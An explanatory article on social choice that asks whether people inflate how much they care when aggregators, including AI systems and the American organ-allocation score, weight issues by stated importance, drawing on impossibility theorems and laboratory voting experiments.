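# Will people exaggerate how much they care when AI systems weight issues by stated importance?

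## What does it mean for an AI system to weight issues by stated importance?

Public bodies and companies use software to turn many people's views into one decision. The software may be a scoring formula, a model trained on people's ratings, or a language model that summarizes thousands of comments. Any such procedure is an aggregator, and the people or groups whose views go into it are its stakeholders. Some aggregators use only what each stakeholder wants, while others also give more weight to stakeholders who say the issue matters a lot to them. Weighting by stated importance can improve decisions, but it also gives people a reason to overstate how much they care.

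Suppose five neighbours share a roof terrace and must decide whether to allow music on it after ten at night. Three would like the music, though they seldom go up there. The other two sleep directly underneath and object. A stakeholder's position is whether they are for or against the proposal. The importance of the issue to them, which political scientists also call salience or preference intensity, is how much they gain from getting their way. A show of hands records only positions, so the music is allowed by three votes to two.

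Now let each neighbour also rate the importance of the issue from 1 to 5. The three in favour honestly say 2 and the two light sleepers honestly say 4. These numbers are their stated importance. The simplest way to use them is to multiply each position by the importance that goes with it and add up:

S = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is +1 for a stakeholder in favour and −1 for one against, and s is the importance that the stakeholder states. The proposal passes if S is positive and fails if it is negative. On the terrace, S = 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4 = −2, so the music stops at ten. If there are several issues, the organiser calculates a separate S for each.

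A utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum of reported benefits, sometimes after multiplying each person's report by a weight. The formula above is the simplest such rule for yes-or-no issues. Even when everyone is honest, it relies on the strong assumption that one person's 4 stands for the same gain as another person's 4. Exaggeration means reporting a higher importance than the true one in order to change the outcome. A high number alone is not a sign of exaggeration, because some people use the top of any scale freely and others hardly ever do.

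If one of the three music lovers on the terrace exaggerates, writing 5 instead of an honest 2, S rises to +1 and the music continues. A report is pivotal when it changes the outcome. The false 5 is pivotal here, but it would not be if both light sleepers also wrote 5, because S would then be −1.

Economists have two standards for rules that discourage this. A rule is strategyproof if no one can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The terrace rule is not strategyproof, because one neighbour gained from a false report. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is each person's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. This standard is weaker because a lie may still help someone in particular cases, as long as nobody can expect in advance to gain from it.

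An example with five neighbours proves that people can have an incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that they act on it. Even when they do, the exaggeration may cancel out or come too late to change a decision.

### Why ask how much people care?

The classic reason for weighting issues by importance is that a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. The political scientist Robert Dahl set out this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* in 1956. If 51 people would each gain 1 unit from a proposal and 49 would each lose 100, the proposal would pass by majority vote, with a total gain of 51 and a total loss of 4,900. Dahl doubted that constitutional rules could solve the problem.

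Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Voting with Preference Intensities*, worked out how much a voting rule can lose by ignoring intensity when there are more than two options. In their model, voters rank the options and may add a double mark wherever they like one option much more than the next. A vegetarian ranking four restaurants, for instance, would put the double mark between the last one with decent vegetarian food and the first one without. The mark means that the voter's benefit from the lower option is at most α times the benefit from the upper one, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. They compare rules by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total benefit to the total benefit of the option the rule picks.

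Kahng and colleagues' proof uses an election with m options and √m equal camps of voters, each with its own favourite. One camp puts double marks throughout its ranking and the others put none. The rankings alone don't distinguish the camps, so even a rule that chooses by lottery must give some camp's favourite a chance of 1 in √m or less, and that may be the only camp that cares much. The marks show which favourite to pick. For a fixed α below 1, the loss from ignoring them grows in proportion to √m if the rule may use a lottery, and at least in proportion to m if it may not.

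These results describe how distortion grows with the number of options, and the increases they guarantee can be modest. With 100 options and α at one half, the bound in the proof for lottery rules guarantees only that distortion rises by a factor of 1.25, and with four restaurants it guarantees no increase.

A follow-up, *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026), finds large losses with far fewer options. It keeps the double marks but treats voters and options as points in a space, and judges a winner by its total distance from the voters. With rankings alone, no rule without a lottery can guarantee a total below three times the minimum. If voters mark every steep gap, a new rule guarantees a ratio below 3, and well below 3 when every voter has such a gap near the top of their ranking. Ignoring marks that voters chose to give can multiply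 the worst-case ratio by at least 3/(2α^⌊m/2⌋ + 1), where the exponent is half the number of options, rounded down. At α of one half, that is a factor of 2 with four options and about 2.8 with ten.

So the case for asking is sound in theory if people answer honestly, as both papers assume. The guarantee below 3 requires voters to mark every steep gap and no others, which no organiser can check. Kahng and colleagues leave strategyproofness to future work.

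### Where the weights sit in an AI system

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat deployed AI systems as rules that turn many people's preferences into one outcome. They find opportunities for collective input throughout development, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing data, labels and training objectives. They also note that some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage, and propose that a democratic body decide those weights. Such group weights differ from stated importance because an organiser assigns them, whereas stakeholders report stated importance themselves and can inflate it.

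An aggregator can weight issues by stated importance explicitly or implicitly. In a scoring formula the weights are explicit, so anyone can read them and ask where they came from. When developers train a model on human feedback, they collect ratings or choices between answers and adjust the model until it produces what people preferred, so any weight on an issue is spread across the model's parameters. A language model that summarises free text also weights implicitly. It may give a submission more space because the author wrote at length or sounded desperate, even though nobody decided that it should.

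Explicit weights can capture a person's priorities as well as a language model's reading of their text does. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to choose between pairs of results that a heart-transplant policy might produce, about 40 pairs each, and computed a set of weights for each person from those choices. Thirteen of the participants also explained themselves in writing. For those thirteen, the weights correctly predicted 82.3% of answers to new questions. Language models given the earlier choices and the written explanations reached 73.1% at best, and 79.2% when they were also given the weights. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of 130 answers (ten per person), which is too small to show that the weights alone predict better, but adding the explanations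 did not improve on the weights.

The clearest example of a deployed system that uses explicit stated importance is the score that has ranked American lung-transplant candidates since March 2023. Chatbots belong to the trained kind. Their developers usually ask raters which of two answers is better, not how much the topic matters to them. Tools that summarise public comments also have no importance ratings unless the organiser adds a question asking for them.

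### The American organ-allocation score

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and a national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), writes the rules for allocating them. OPTN has long sorted candidates into classes. For hearts, there are six classes based on urgency, and a candidate in a lower class cannot rank above one in a higher class, however strong their case on other grounds. OPTN is replacing the classes, organ by organ, with a system called continuous distribution. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts* (2023) explains that each candidate gets points for several factors, and that no single factor can keep a candidate from ranking above another.

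The total, called a composite allocation score, is a weighted sum. A rating scale gives the candidate between zero and full marks on each attribute, such as medical urgency or distance from the donor hospital. OPTN multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight and adds up the results. Medical data can help set the rating scales, but the weights depend on value judgments, such as how much a child's claim should count against a sicker adult's, so OPTN asked the public about them.

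It used the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants see two attributes at a time and say which matters more, all else being equal, and by how much. In the standard version, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977, each answer is a ratio. If someone says urgency is twice as important as youth, and youth is twice as important as a long wait, the weights are in the proportion 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. Because the weights must total 100%, a respondent can raise one attribute's weight only by lowering the others.

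The lung exercise took place in the summer of 2020, and Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reported its results. The heart exercise was open to anyone from January to March 2024 and drew 702 responses. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, gives the weights by type of respondent:

| Attribute of the candidate | Patients and caregivers (138) | General public (66) | Transplant hospital staff (396) | Organ procurement staff (90) | Laboratory staff (12) | Overall |
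|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly urgent | 37.5% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| A child | 22.4% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Prior living donor | 13.8% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Biologically hard to match | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| Good outlook after transplant | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Long wait | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
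| Very near the donor | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Weights like these could decide who gets a heart transplant. Suppose two candidates differ only in that the first is at 90% of the urgency scale, while the second is at 60% but once donated a kidney. With the overall weights, the first candidate gets 33.7 points for urgency. The second gets 22.4 for urgency and 14.1 for the donation, a total of 36.5, and goes first. If the donation were worth only 5 points, the first candidate would go first.

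Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that respondents have reason to skew their answers. Transplant centres want to perform many transplants. A small rural centre gains if hearts may travel far, so its staff have a motive to understate the importance of distance, while staff at an urban centre have the opposite motive. Patients and their families have a motive to exaggerate the importance of whichever attributes would move them up the list. Incentives also affect the choice of attributes, since a centre will favour one-year or five-year survival as the measure of success depending on which makes its record look better.

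Their most concrete example is the weight for prior living donors, which they give as 13.9%, citing a survey report by Cummiskey and colleagues. Having donated an organ does not make a patient sicker. They reason that the weight should apparently be zero for a fixed pool of patients, so something other than medical urgency must have shaped the answers. They also offer an innocent explanation, which is that rewarding past donors may encourage future ones.

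This is an argument from incentives. Anagnostides and colleagues document who would gain from which answer, but they do not measure exaggeration, which would require knowing what respondents truly thought.

The published table gives little support to the suspicion that patients inflated the donor weight for their own benefit. Patients and hospital staff both arrived at 13.8%, and the highest figure came from the general public. Few heart patients can have been living donors, so most had nothing to gain from it. According to Messick, members of OPTN's heart committee attributed the unexpectedly high weight to the many patients and caregivers who took part and who presumably wanted to encourage donation. That explanation does not fit well either, because the patients' figure is below the overall one. Patients did give slightly more weight than hospital staff to a long wait and slightly less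 to children, as self-interested adult patients would. But the differences are 0.3 and 2.5 percentage points, and honest disagreement could also produce them.

The table does not separate rural from urban centres, so it cannot be used to test the argument about distance. Public comments on the results suggest that motives are more mixed than the argument implies. In OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024), one attendee at a regional meeting objected to the low weight for nearness because their own centre was hard to reach and had to pass up organs. Other commenters worried about small programmes that cannot afford the machines that keep a heart usable on a long journey. A remote centre may thus want nearness to count for more, and an analyst trying to correct for rural bias could easily correct in the wrong direction.

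How far one exaggerating respondent could have moved the result depends on how the groups were combined. The overall column equals, to the printed decimal, the plain average of the five group columns, so the 12 laboratory workers apparently counted for as much as the 396 hospital staff. (Averaging the table by headcount gives just under 14% for prior donors, which probably accounts for the 13.9%.) If each group's figure is an average over its members, a laboratory worker who claimed 50% for prior donors instead of an honest 14% would have raised the overall weight by 0.6 of a percentage point. The same claim from a hospital employee would have raised it by about 0.02. Weighting the groups equally keeps the largest from dominating the rest, but it also gives members of the smallest a reason to exaggerate that hardly anyone else has.

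OPTN (2024) also told participants that the exercise's results are advisory and that a committee is responsible for the policy. For lungs, the committee chose a 20% weight for children after an analysis using machine learning showed that a higher weight would hardly improve their access to transplants. The heart committee was still trying out weights in May 2025, when OPTN (2025) recorded a plan to test setting the weight for waiting time to zero. The heart score was still under consideration in 2026, so exaggeration in the 2024 exercise cannot yet have determined who received a heart.

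Stronger evidence of strategic behaviour comes from elsewhere in the same system. In 2018 a new rule gave heart patients on a balloon pump a relatively high priority, and the share of patients whom doctors kept on such a pump until transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues regard this as gaming, but grant that a clinician might call it sound judgement about patients whom the tiers misclassify. The rise shows that transplant centres respond when priority depends on something they control. However, an auditor can ask whether a patient needed a pump, while nobody can audit how much a surgeon really cares about distance.

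Zilberstein and colleagues, from the same research group, ask the public about results (life-years gained, deaths on the waiting list and miles flown) because they think it is a mistake to ask about attributes, which are only means. Their 26 respondents put 37% of the weight on life-years and 4% on miles. The method allows for answers that miss a respondent's true view by a small margin, but it doesn't protect against someone who answers every question as a person with different values would. Those answers would be perfectly consistent, so the procedure would infer the false weights with full confidence, and Zilberstein and colleagues would then average them with everyone else's.

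## When does it pay to exaggerate how much you care?

Whether overstating an issue's importance helps a stakeholder depends on the rule that combines the answers. The easiest rule to exploit is the one in the roof terrace example, where the organiser adds up the ratings in favour and subtracts those against. Stakeholders don't have a fixed number of points to divide among issues, so rating one issue highly doesn't limit how highly they can rate another.

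Suppose a council asks three residents whether they want a bus lane and how much it matters to them, from 0 to 10. Ana supports the lane, and its true importance to her is 3. Cal also supports it, with a true importance of 1, and Ben opposes it, with a true importance of 5. If all three are honest, the sum is 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 and the proposal fails. That is the right result by the utilitarian standard, because Ben would lose 5 from the lane and the other two would gain only 4 between them.

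If Ana writes 10 instead, the sum rises to +6 and the lane goes ahead, though any rating above 4 would be enough. Even Cal, who hardly cares, could change the decision alone by writing 3. Ben may expect this and write 10 himself, but he would still lose, because with Ana and Ben both at 10 and Cal at an honest 1, the sum is +1. If all three write 10, it is +10.

Once everyone writes the top number, the ratings no longer differ according to how much people care. On a scale that ends at M, the sum is M times the number of supporters minus M times the number of opponents, so the larger side always wins. This is the same as majority rule, so the council still has the problem that led it to ask about importance. A scale from 0 to 100 would not help, because everyone would write 100.

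Ana doesn't have to guess what the others will write, because a higher number from her can never turn a pass into a fail. Writing 10 therefore never leaves her worse off than writing an honest 3, and sometimes leaves her better off. For all three residents, writing 10 is what game theorists call a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the others do, and better than each alternative in some cases.

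Exaggeration does more damage when only some people do it. If Ana honestly rates the lane's importance at 3 and four opponents honestly rate it at 2 each, the sum is 3 − 8 = −5 and the lane fails, as it would in a majority vote. If Ana alone writes 10, the sum is +2 and it passes. The council gets the same decision as a majority vote when everyone exaggerates to the limit, but it can get a worse one when a single person exaggerates among honest people.

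### Why a cleverer rule cannot fully solve the problem

The council might try to remove the temptation to exaggerate, for instance by discounting very high ratings. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, proved that without payments, a rule can be both ex ante Pareto efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person always gets their favourite option. A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule would raise one person's expected benefit without lowering someone else's, judged before people learn their own preferences. Payments can restore honesty, but they have drawbacks of their own.

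The theorem covers any case with at least two people and at least two options. Each person privately knows how much they would benefit from each option, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule takes everyone's reported benefits and chooses an option, possibly by lottery. People's preferences may be correlated or lean towards one side, as long as they vary continuously and every combination of benefits is possible. The rule may be any function from reports to choices, so the theorem applies to a trained model as well as to a simple sum.

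The first half of the proof shows that the efficient rules are exactly the weighted utilitarian ones, which give each person a fixed weight and pick the option with the largest weighted sum of reported benefits. Every rule produces a list of expected benefits, one per person. An organiser can toss a coin between two rules, so any mixture of two achievable lists is also achievable, which makes the set of lists convex. An efficient list lies on the outer edge of this set, so there are weights that give it the highest weighted total available. A rule with the highest average weighted total must also pick the option with the highest weighted sum in practically every case, because otherwise the organiser could raise the average by changing those choices. Conversely, every weighted utilitarian rule is efficient. Exact ties have zero probability, so each set of weights leads to a single best list,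 and no other rule can make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

The second half shows that weighted utilitarian rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the weights add up to 1. Unless the rule is dictatorial, at least two people have positive weights, so at least one of them, say Dana, has a weight of half or less. Raising her report for her favourite option can only help it win, and lowering her report for her least favourite can only make it less likely to win. So whatever the others do, she does at least as well by reporting 1 for her best option and 0 for her worst.

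Kikuchi and Koriyama then have to show that Dana sometimes does strictly better. With two options, her favourite, a, beats the alternative, b, when

λ(vₐ − v_b) > S_b − Sₐ

where λ is Dana's weight, the v's are her reported benefits, and the S's are the weighted totals from everyone else. The left side can never exceed λ. If the others are honest, the right side can fall anywhere between −(1 − λ) and 1 − λ. Because λ is at most one half, that range includes every value that Dana can produce on the left. So however large a gap she already reports, there is some chance that a slightly larger one would tip the result. Someone with more than half the weight could reach a gap that settles the matter for certain, and would gain nothing by going further.

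Dana's true benefits are almost never exactly 1 and 0, so her honest report is almost never the most extreme one. This means she gains on average by exaggerating when everyone else is honest, so the rule is not Bayesian incentive compatible. Dictatorship is an exception because the dictator gets their favourite anyway and nobody else has any influence. As a corollary, Kikuchi and Koriyama show that with two options, the most extreme report is weakly dominant for everyone if nobody holds more than half the weight. This applies to the bus lane, where the weights are one third each.

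The theorem proves only that an incentive exists for people who care only about the outcome and take any expected gain, however small. It doesn't measure how much a society loses. A rule that keeps people honest could still come close to full efficiency, and Kikuchi and Koriyama leave the size of the gap to future research. The theorem also assumes that people's reports are the only evidence of how much they care. If the council knows who lives on the street, it has evidence that Ana cannot change by writing a different number. Finally, the theorem covers one decision at a time. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2007 result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, who showed that an organiser can approximate any efficient rule by linking many independent decisions of the same kind.

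### What honest rules can still do

Majority rule on two options is strategyproof because it ignores how much people care, and a vote for the option you like less can only help that option. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, state that under any Bayesian incentive compatible rule for two options, the importance a supporter reports cannot change the average chance they face that the proposal passes. The same holds for each opponent. This result assumes that one person's preferences carry no information about another's.

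A resident who would gain 3 from the bus lane and one who would gain 8 both want it to have the highest possible chance of passing. If a rating of 8 gave it a 60% chance and a rating of 3 gave it 50%, both would write 8. The only way to stop the first resident from copying the second is to make the lane's chance the same for both ratings.

An organiser can still weight votes by what is known about importance before anyone answers. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, showed that with two options, independent preferences and no payments, a weighted majority gives the highest expected total benefit of all rules under which no one expects to gain by lying. Each person's vote is weighted by how much they can be expected to gain if their side wins. If shopkeepers on a bus route typically have twice as much at stake as passengers, each shopkeeper's vote counts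 double, whatever that shopkeeper claims.

The argument for this is short when people are alike in advance. We can replace any rule that uses reported intensities and keeps people honest with one that ignores intensities. For each possible split into supporters and opponents, the new rule passes the proposal with the old rule's average chance of passing it. Everyone's prospects stay the same on average, so people remain honest and the expected total benefit doesn't change. Azrieli, Jain and Kim give the best rule for this case, which is a vote with a threshold. If opponents lose three times as much on average as supporters gain, a proposal put to 100 people should need more than 75 votes. A supermajority requirement can protect a minority that usually cares more, but it can't adjust for the unusual case in which the majority cares more.

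An exception arises when an organiser must treat everyone alike even though their stakes are known to differ. Azrieli and colleagues construct an example with three people. Two of them nearly always stand to gain 10 or lose 100 from a project, and the third nearly always stands to gain or lose 1. Each is equally likely to gain or lose. The best rule that counts only votes is unanimity, because a single opponent is quite likely to be someone who would lose 100. Unanimity gives an expected total benefit of about 2.6. A rule that also approves the project when people report stakes of 10, 10 and −1 raises this to about 5.

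However, the third person could then block the project by reporting −100. To remove that incentive, the rule also approves the project if all three people report −100, which almost never happens when they are honest. The other two both report −100 as often as they both report 10, so the third person faces a one-in-four chance of approval whatever they report. This works in theory, but it requires the organiser and all the participants to know exactly how likely each preference is. Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring strategyproofness, which doesn't depend on such knowledge, would rule out every scheme of this kind.

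### Three or more options

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, is a well-known impossibility result about voting. It concerns voters who misreport the order of their preferences, not voters who exaggerate how much they care. Gibbard (1977) states it precisely in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. If a rule uses people's rankings to choose a single option, without using chance, then someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one person is a dictator, or at most two options can ever win.

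The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out majority rule on two options, even though it requires strategyproofness, a stricter standard of honesty than the Bayesian incentive compatibility that Kikuchi and Koriyama use. Their theorem applies to two options as well because it also requires efficiency, which majority rule fails to achieve because it ignores how much people care.

Lotteries do little to solve this problem. An organiser could put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and adopt its first choice. Nobody would gain by lying, but an option that is the first choice of one voter in ten would win one time in ten, and the result still wouldn't depend on how strongly people feel. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a random mixture of rules that each either give only one voter any influence or can choose between only two fixed options.

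Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the original theorem from a more general one that doesn't depend on the form of the ballot. Outside trivial cases, no procedure that leaves nothing to chance can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. This makes exaggeration harder with three options than with two. Suppose the council adds a cycle lane as a third option, and Ana likes it less than the bus lane but more than no change. She should give the cycle lane 10 if the real contest is between it and no change, but 0 if the contest is between the two lanes. People who know how others are likely to vote can therefore exaggerate more effectively.

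In large elections, a strategic voter with such a forecast can do no better than to give each candidate either the maximum number of points or none. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, studied rules that add up the points on voters' ballots. In their model, a voter's chance of changing the winner from candidate B to candidate A is proportional to how many more points the voter gives A than B. Each extra point for a candidate therefore changes the voter's expected benefit by the same amount, so if the first point is worth giving, the voter should give the maximum, and otherwise none. A middle grade can be equally good only when the voter is indifferent between giving the maximum and giving nothing.

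So rating every candidate from 0 to 10 leads to the same possible winners as approval voting, in which voters approve or reject each candidate. Nuñez and Laslier also considered ballots on which voters divide a fixed number of points among the candidates. Strategic voters put all their points on one candidate, which makes this rule equivalent to ordinary voting for a single candidate.

In small elections, however, a middle grade can be a voter's best choice. Nuñez and Laslier describe an election with seven voters and three candidates, in which each voter gives each candidate 0, 1 or 2 points. Two of the voters value their favourite at 6, their second choice at 1 and their last choice at 0. Given how the others vote, these two do best by giving their second choice 1 point. If either gave 2, the second choice would win outright and their favourite would have no chance. If either gave 0, the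 second choice would drop out of a tie with the candidate they like least. With ties settled by lot, giving 1 point has an expected value of about 1.11 for each of them, compared with 1 for giving 0 or 2.

That exception requires a third candidate. On a yes-or-no question like the bus lane, the extreme rating is weakly dominant however few people take part. Nuñez and Laslier acknowledge that the experiments available to them had not shown voters concentrating on extreme grades, even though different ballots tended to elect the same candidate.

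*Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) gives a more hopeful result for three or more options: when the options are symmetric in advance, an incentive-compatible rule that uses intensity can achieve a higher total benefit than any rule based on rankings alone. This works because a third option gives people something to trade off. Someone who likes the middle option nearly as much as the best one would rather have it for certain than toss a coin between the best and the worst, while someone who finds it nearly as bad as the worst would rather toss the coin. Offering this choice can reveal how people rate the middle option relative to the other two, but not how much the whole issue matters to them.

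### Groups that exaggerate, and how much everyone loses

Stakeholders can be organisations, which face the same temptation to exaggerate as individuals. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) studies groups that each control a block of votes and choose between two options. A group can split its block in proportion to its members' views or give the whole block to the side most of its members favour. A group divided 51 to 49 that casts its whole block for one side acts as if its members were unanimous.

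If every group holds less than half the votes, winner-take-all is the weakly dominant strategy for each of them. Yet some other arrangement would always make every group better off, so the groups face a prisoner's dilemma. Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate this with three American states and their electoral votes. Each state's internal margin is random, with every value equally likely. A member gets +1 if the decision goes their way and −1 if it does not, and the table shows the average benefit to a state's members.

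| State | Electoral votes | All states use winner-take-all | All states split their votes proportionally | Proportional reports, with equal weight for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 29 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.271 |
| New York | 29 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.271 |
| Wyoming | 3 | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.271 |

Under winner-take-all, any two of the three states can outvote the third, so Wyoming has as much influence as Florida. If the states agreed to report their margins honestly, Wyoming would lose nearly all of that influence. If they also agreed to give each state equal weight, every state would gain. An appeal for honesty alone may therefore fail, and with good reason, because some groups would be worse off if everyone complied and the weights stayed the same.

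All but two American states use winner-take-all in presidential elections. When Colorado voted in 2004 on whether to split its electoral votes proportionally, only 34.1% supported the change. This fits the theory, although states may have kept the rule for other reasons.

Kikuchi and Koriyama point out that their groups can also stand for individuals who alone know how strongly they feel. Read this way, the table covers three people with equal weights. Each can expect a benefit of 0.271 if they all report honestly, but only 0.250, about 8% less, if they all exaggerate to the limit.

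Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that, for large numbers of people, the expected benefit is proportional to the correlation between true and reported preferences, with support counted as positive and opposition as negative. Their formula assumes that preferences are independent and that neither side starts with an advantage. If every intensity is equally common, the correlation falls from 1 under honesty to about 0.87 when everyone exaggerates fully, so people lose about 13% of the benefit. The loss is small when most people care about equally, and it grows when a few care far more than the rest. If nine people in ten have an importance of about 1 and the tenth has an importance of about 10, the formula gives a loss of about 42%.

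### One voice among thousands

When thousands of people answer a consultation, a single rating almost never decides the result, so exaggerating may seem hardly worth the trouble. Suppose 10,000 other residents rate the bus lane honestly and independently, with their answers spread evenly from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly in favour). The standard deviation of their total is about 577. Ana changes the outcome by writing 10 instead of 3 only if that total is between −10 and −3, and the probability of that is about 1 in 200. With a million other residents, the probability is about 1 in 2,000.

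These chances assume an evenly balanced contest. If 55% of the 10,000 residents support the lane and feel as strongly on average as its opponents, the expected total is +5,000. That is almost nine standard deviations from a tie, so nothing Ana writes will change the result.

So the motive to exaggerate is weak in a large group, and often negligible. But exaggerating takes no extra effort, since Ana has already opened the form and a 10 is as easy to write as a 3. In a balanced contest, writing 10 also gives her more than three times the influence of writing 3, whether she is one of ten thousand people or one of a million.

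She loses nothing material by exaggerating, so other motives can easily decide what she does. In the balanced contest with 10,000 others, the false rating is worth about 0.015 points to her, on a scale where the lane itself is worth 3. A slight dislike of lying could outweigh that, and so could a slight wish to make a point, which might lead her to write 10 without thinking about strategy.

Organised groups have a much stronger motive to exaggerate than individuals do. Suppose a bus users' association has 500 members among the 10,000 residents, each with a true importance of 3, and the association uses its newsletter to ask them all to write 10. If they do, the total rises by 3,500, about six times its standard deviation. Together they would almost certainly decide an otherwise balanced contest, even though no single member could expect to make a difference.

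## Do people exaggerate when it pays?

In a real consultation, only the respondent knows how much an issue matters to them, so an observer can't tell an exaggerated answer from a sincere one. Experimenters get round this by assigning preferences through payment. For example, they might tell a subject that she will earn the most if her group spends 85% of its budget on a certain project, and less the further the result is from that figure. Economists call this an induced preference. Experimenters can then compare what each subject reports with the preference they were assigned.

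Several experiments of this kind use the mean rule, which adopts the average of the numbers people report. Their subjects propose budgets or choose points on a line rather than rate how important an issue is. But the mean rule, like adding up ratings, rewards exaggeration because a more extreme number pulls the result further.

### Dividing a budget by averaging

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) recruited 120 people, mainly students, to a laboratory in Karlsruhe and put them in groups of five. Each group had to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each subject had an ideal division and earned 2 euros in any round where the group chose exactly that division, but much less if the result was even slightly different. Groups played 24 rounds, with three sets of ideals. For each set, subjects knew only their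 own ideal for the first five rounds, then saw everyone's for the next three.

In one set, the five members' ideal splits across the three projects were (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). If everyone is honest, the mean rule gives 23, 22.6 and 54.4. The fifth member wants 85 for the third project and can raise its share to 57.4 by asking for all 100 to go there, but under the payment formula this earns her little more than one extra cent. If the first member does this instead, the result moves to 19, 18.6 and 62.4, very close to his ideal, and he earns an extra 36 cents.

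Half the groups used the mean rule, and their members soon stopped reporting honestly. Excluding one role in which honesty was the best strategy, only 5.7% of their reports matched the subject's ideal. In the rounds where subjects knew only their own ideals, the share of honest reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Game theory predicted that subjects in 18 of the experiment's 20 roles would put the whole budget on one project. About 36% of all reports exactly matched the prediction for their role, and nearly half came within 10% of it.

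Subjects did worse when the best strategy was hard to see. In one set of ideals, two of the five members should have put everything on a project other than their favorite. Only 11% of reports in that set matched the prediction, but 28% were the best reply to what the rest of the group had done in the previous round. Many subjects were therefore still trying to steer the result.

The other groups used a normalised median rule, which takes the middle of the five proposals for each project and then scales the three middle figures to add up to 100. With the ideals above, honest reports have middle figures of 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One extreme proposal usually has little effect on a middle figure, so exaggeration rarely helps. But because of the scaling, it sometimes can. If the first member reports (35, 35, 30), the middle figures become 10, 10 and 30, which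 scale to exactly his ideal of 20, 20 and 60. None of the subjects who had such an opportunity found it.

Even so, only 19% of reports under the normalised median were honest, although honesty was part of the predicted strategy for 18 of the 20 roles. This seems to be because lying usually did the subject no harm. If the rest of the group had been honest, about 60% of reports would have served the subject as well as any other report, and most of those were false. Members who could decide the result were honest more often than the others. When everyone's ideals were visible, they were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. A few subjects wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others.

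| | Mean rule | Normalised median rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, all roles | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Group results identical to the honest result | 0% | 13.5% |
| Results that no change could improve for one member without hurting another | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 33 cents | 39 cents |

Under the mean rule, misreporting changed the decision in all 288 rounds, though only slightly in some. These changes were not necessarily harmful. In the example above, honest reports would earn the five members an average of 28 cents. If all of them exaggerated as predicted, the decision would match the first member's ideal exactly and the average would be 57 cents, mostly because the payment formula pays so much for a perfect match.

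Puppe and Rollmann chose the ideals so that the two rules would lead to the same division if everyone followed the predicted strategy. People therefore earned less under the mean rule because they exaggerated imperfectly, and sometimes in the wrong direction. The size of the gap in earnings depends on the payment formula and the ideals, so it may differ for other budgets.

### How results teach people to exaggerate

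People do not always exaggerate as much as theory predicts. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011), subjects voted on the quantity of a single public good, and the average of their votes set the quantity. Subjects did not strongly misreport the preferences the experiment had assigned them, and the quantities chosen fell between what honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced.

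Experience may account for some of the difference. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested this by having 168 students in Milan play 25 rounds of a game in groups of 21. In each round, each student had a position between 0 and 20 and chose a number in the same range. The group's result was the average of the 21 numbers, and students earned more the closer it was to their own position. Theory predicts that students with positions below 10 will choose 0 and those with positions above 10 will choose 20.

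In one version, subjects knew that each position from 0 to 20 belonged to exactly one person. Over the whole session, 44% of choices were the predicted extreme, 9% were honest, and the rest were somewhere in between or harder to explain. More than a third of these subjects never chose their own position. In a second version, subjects did not know how the positions were distributed and behaved in much the same way.

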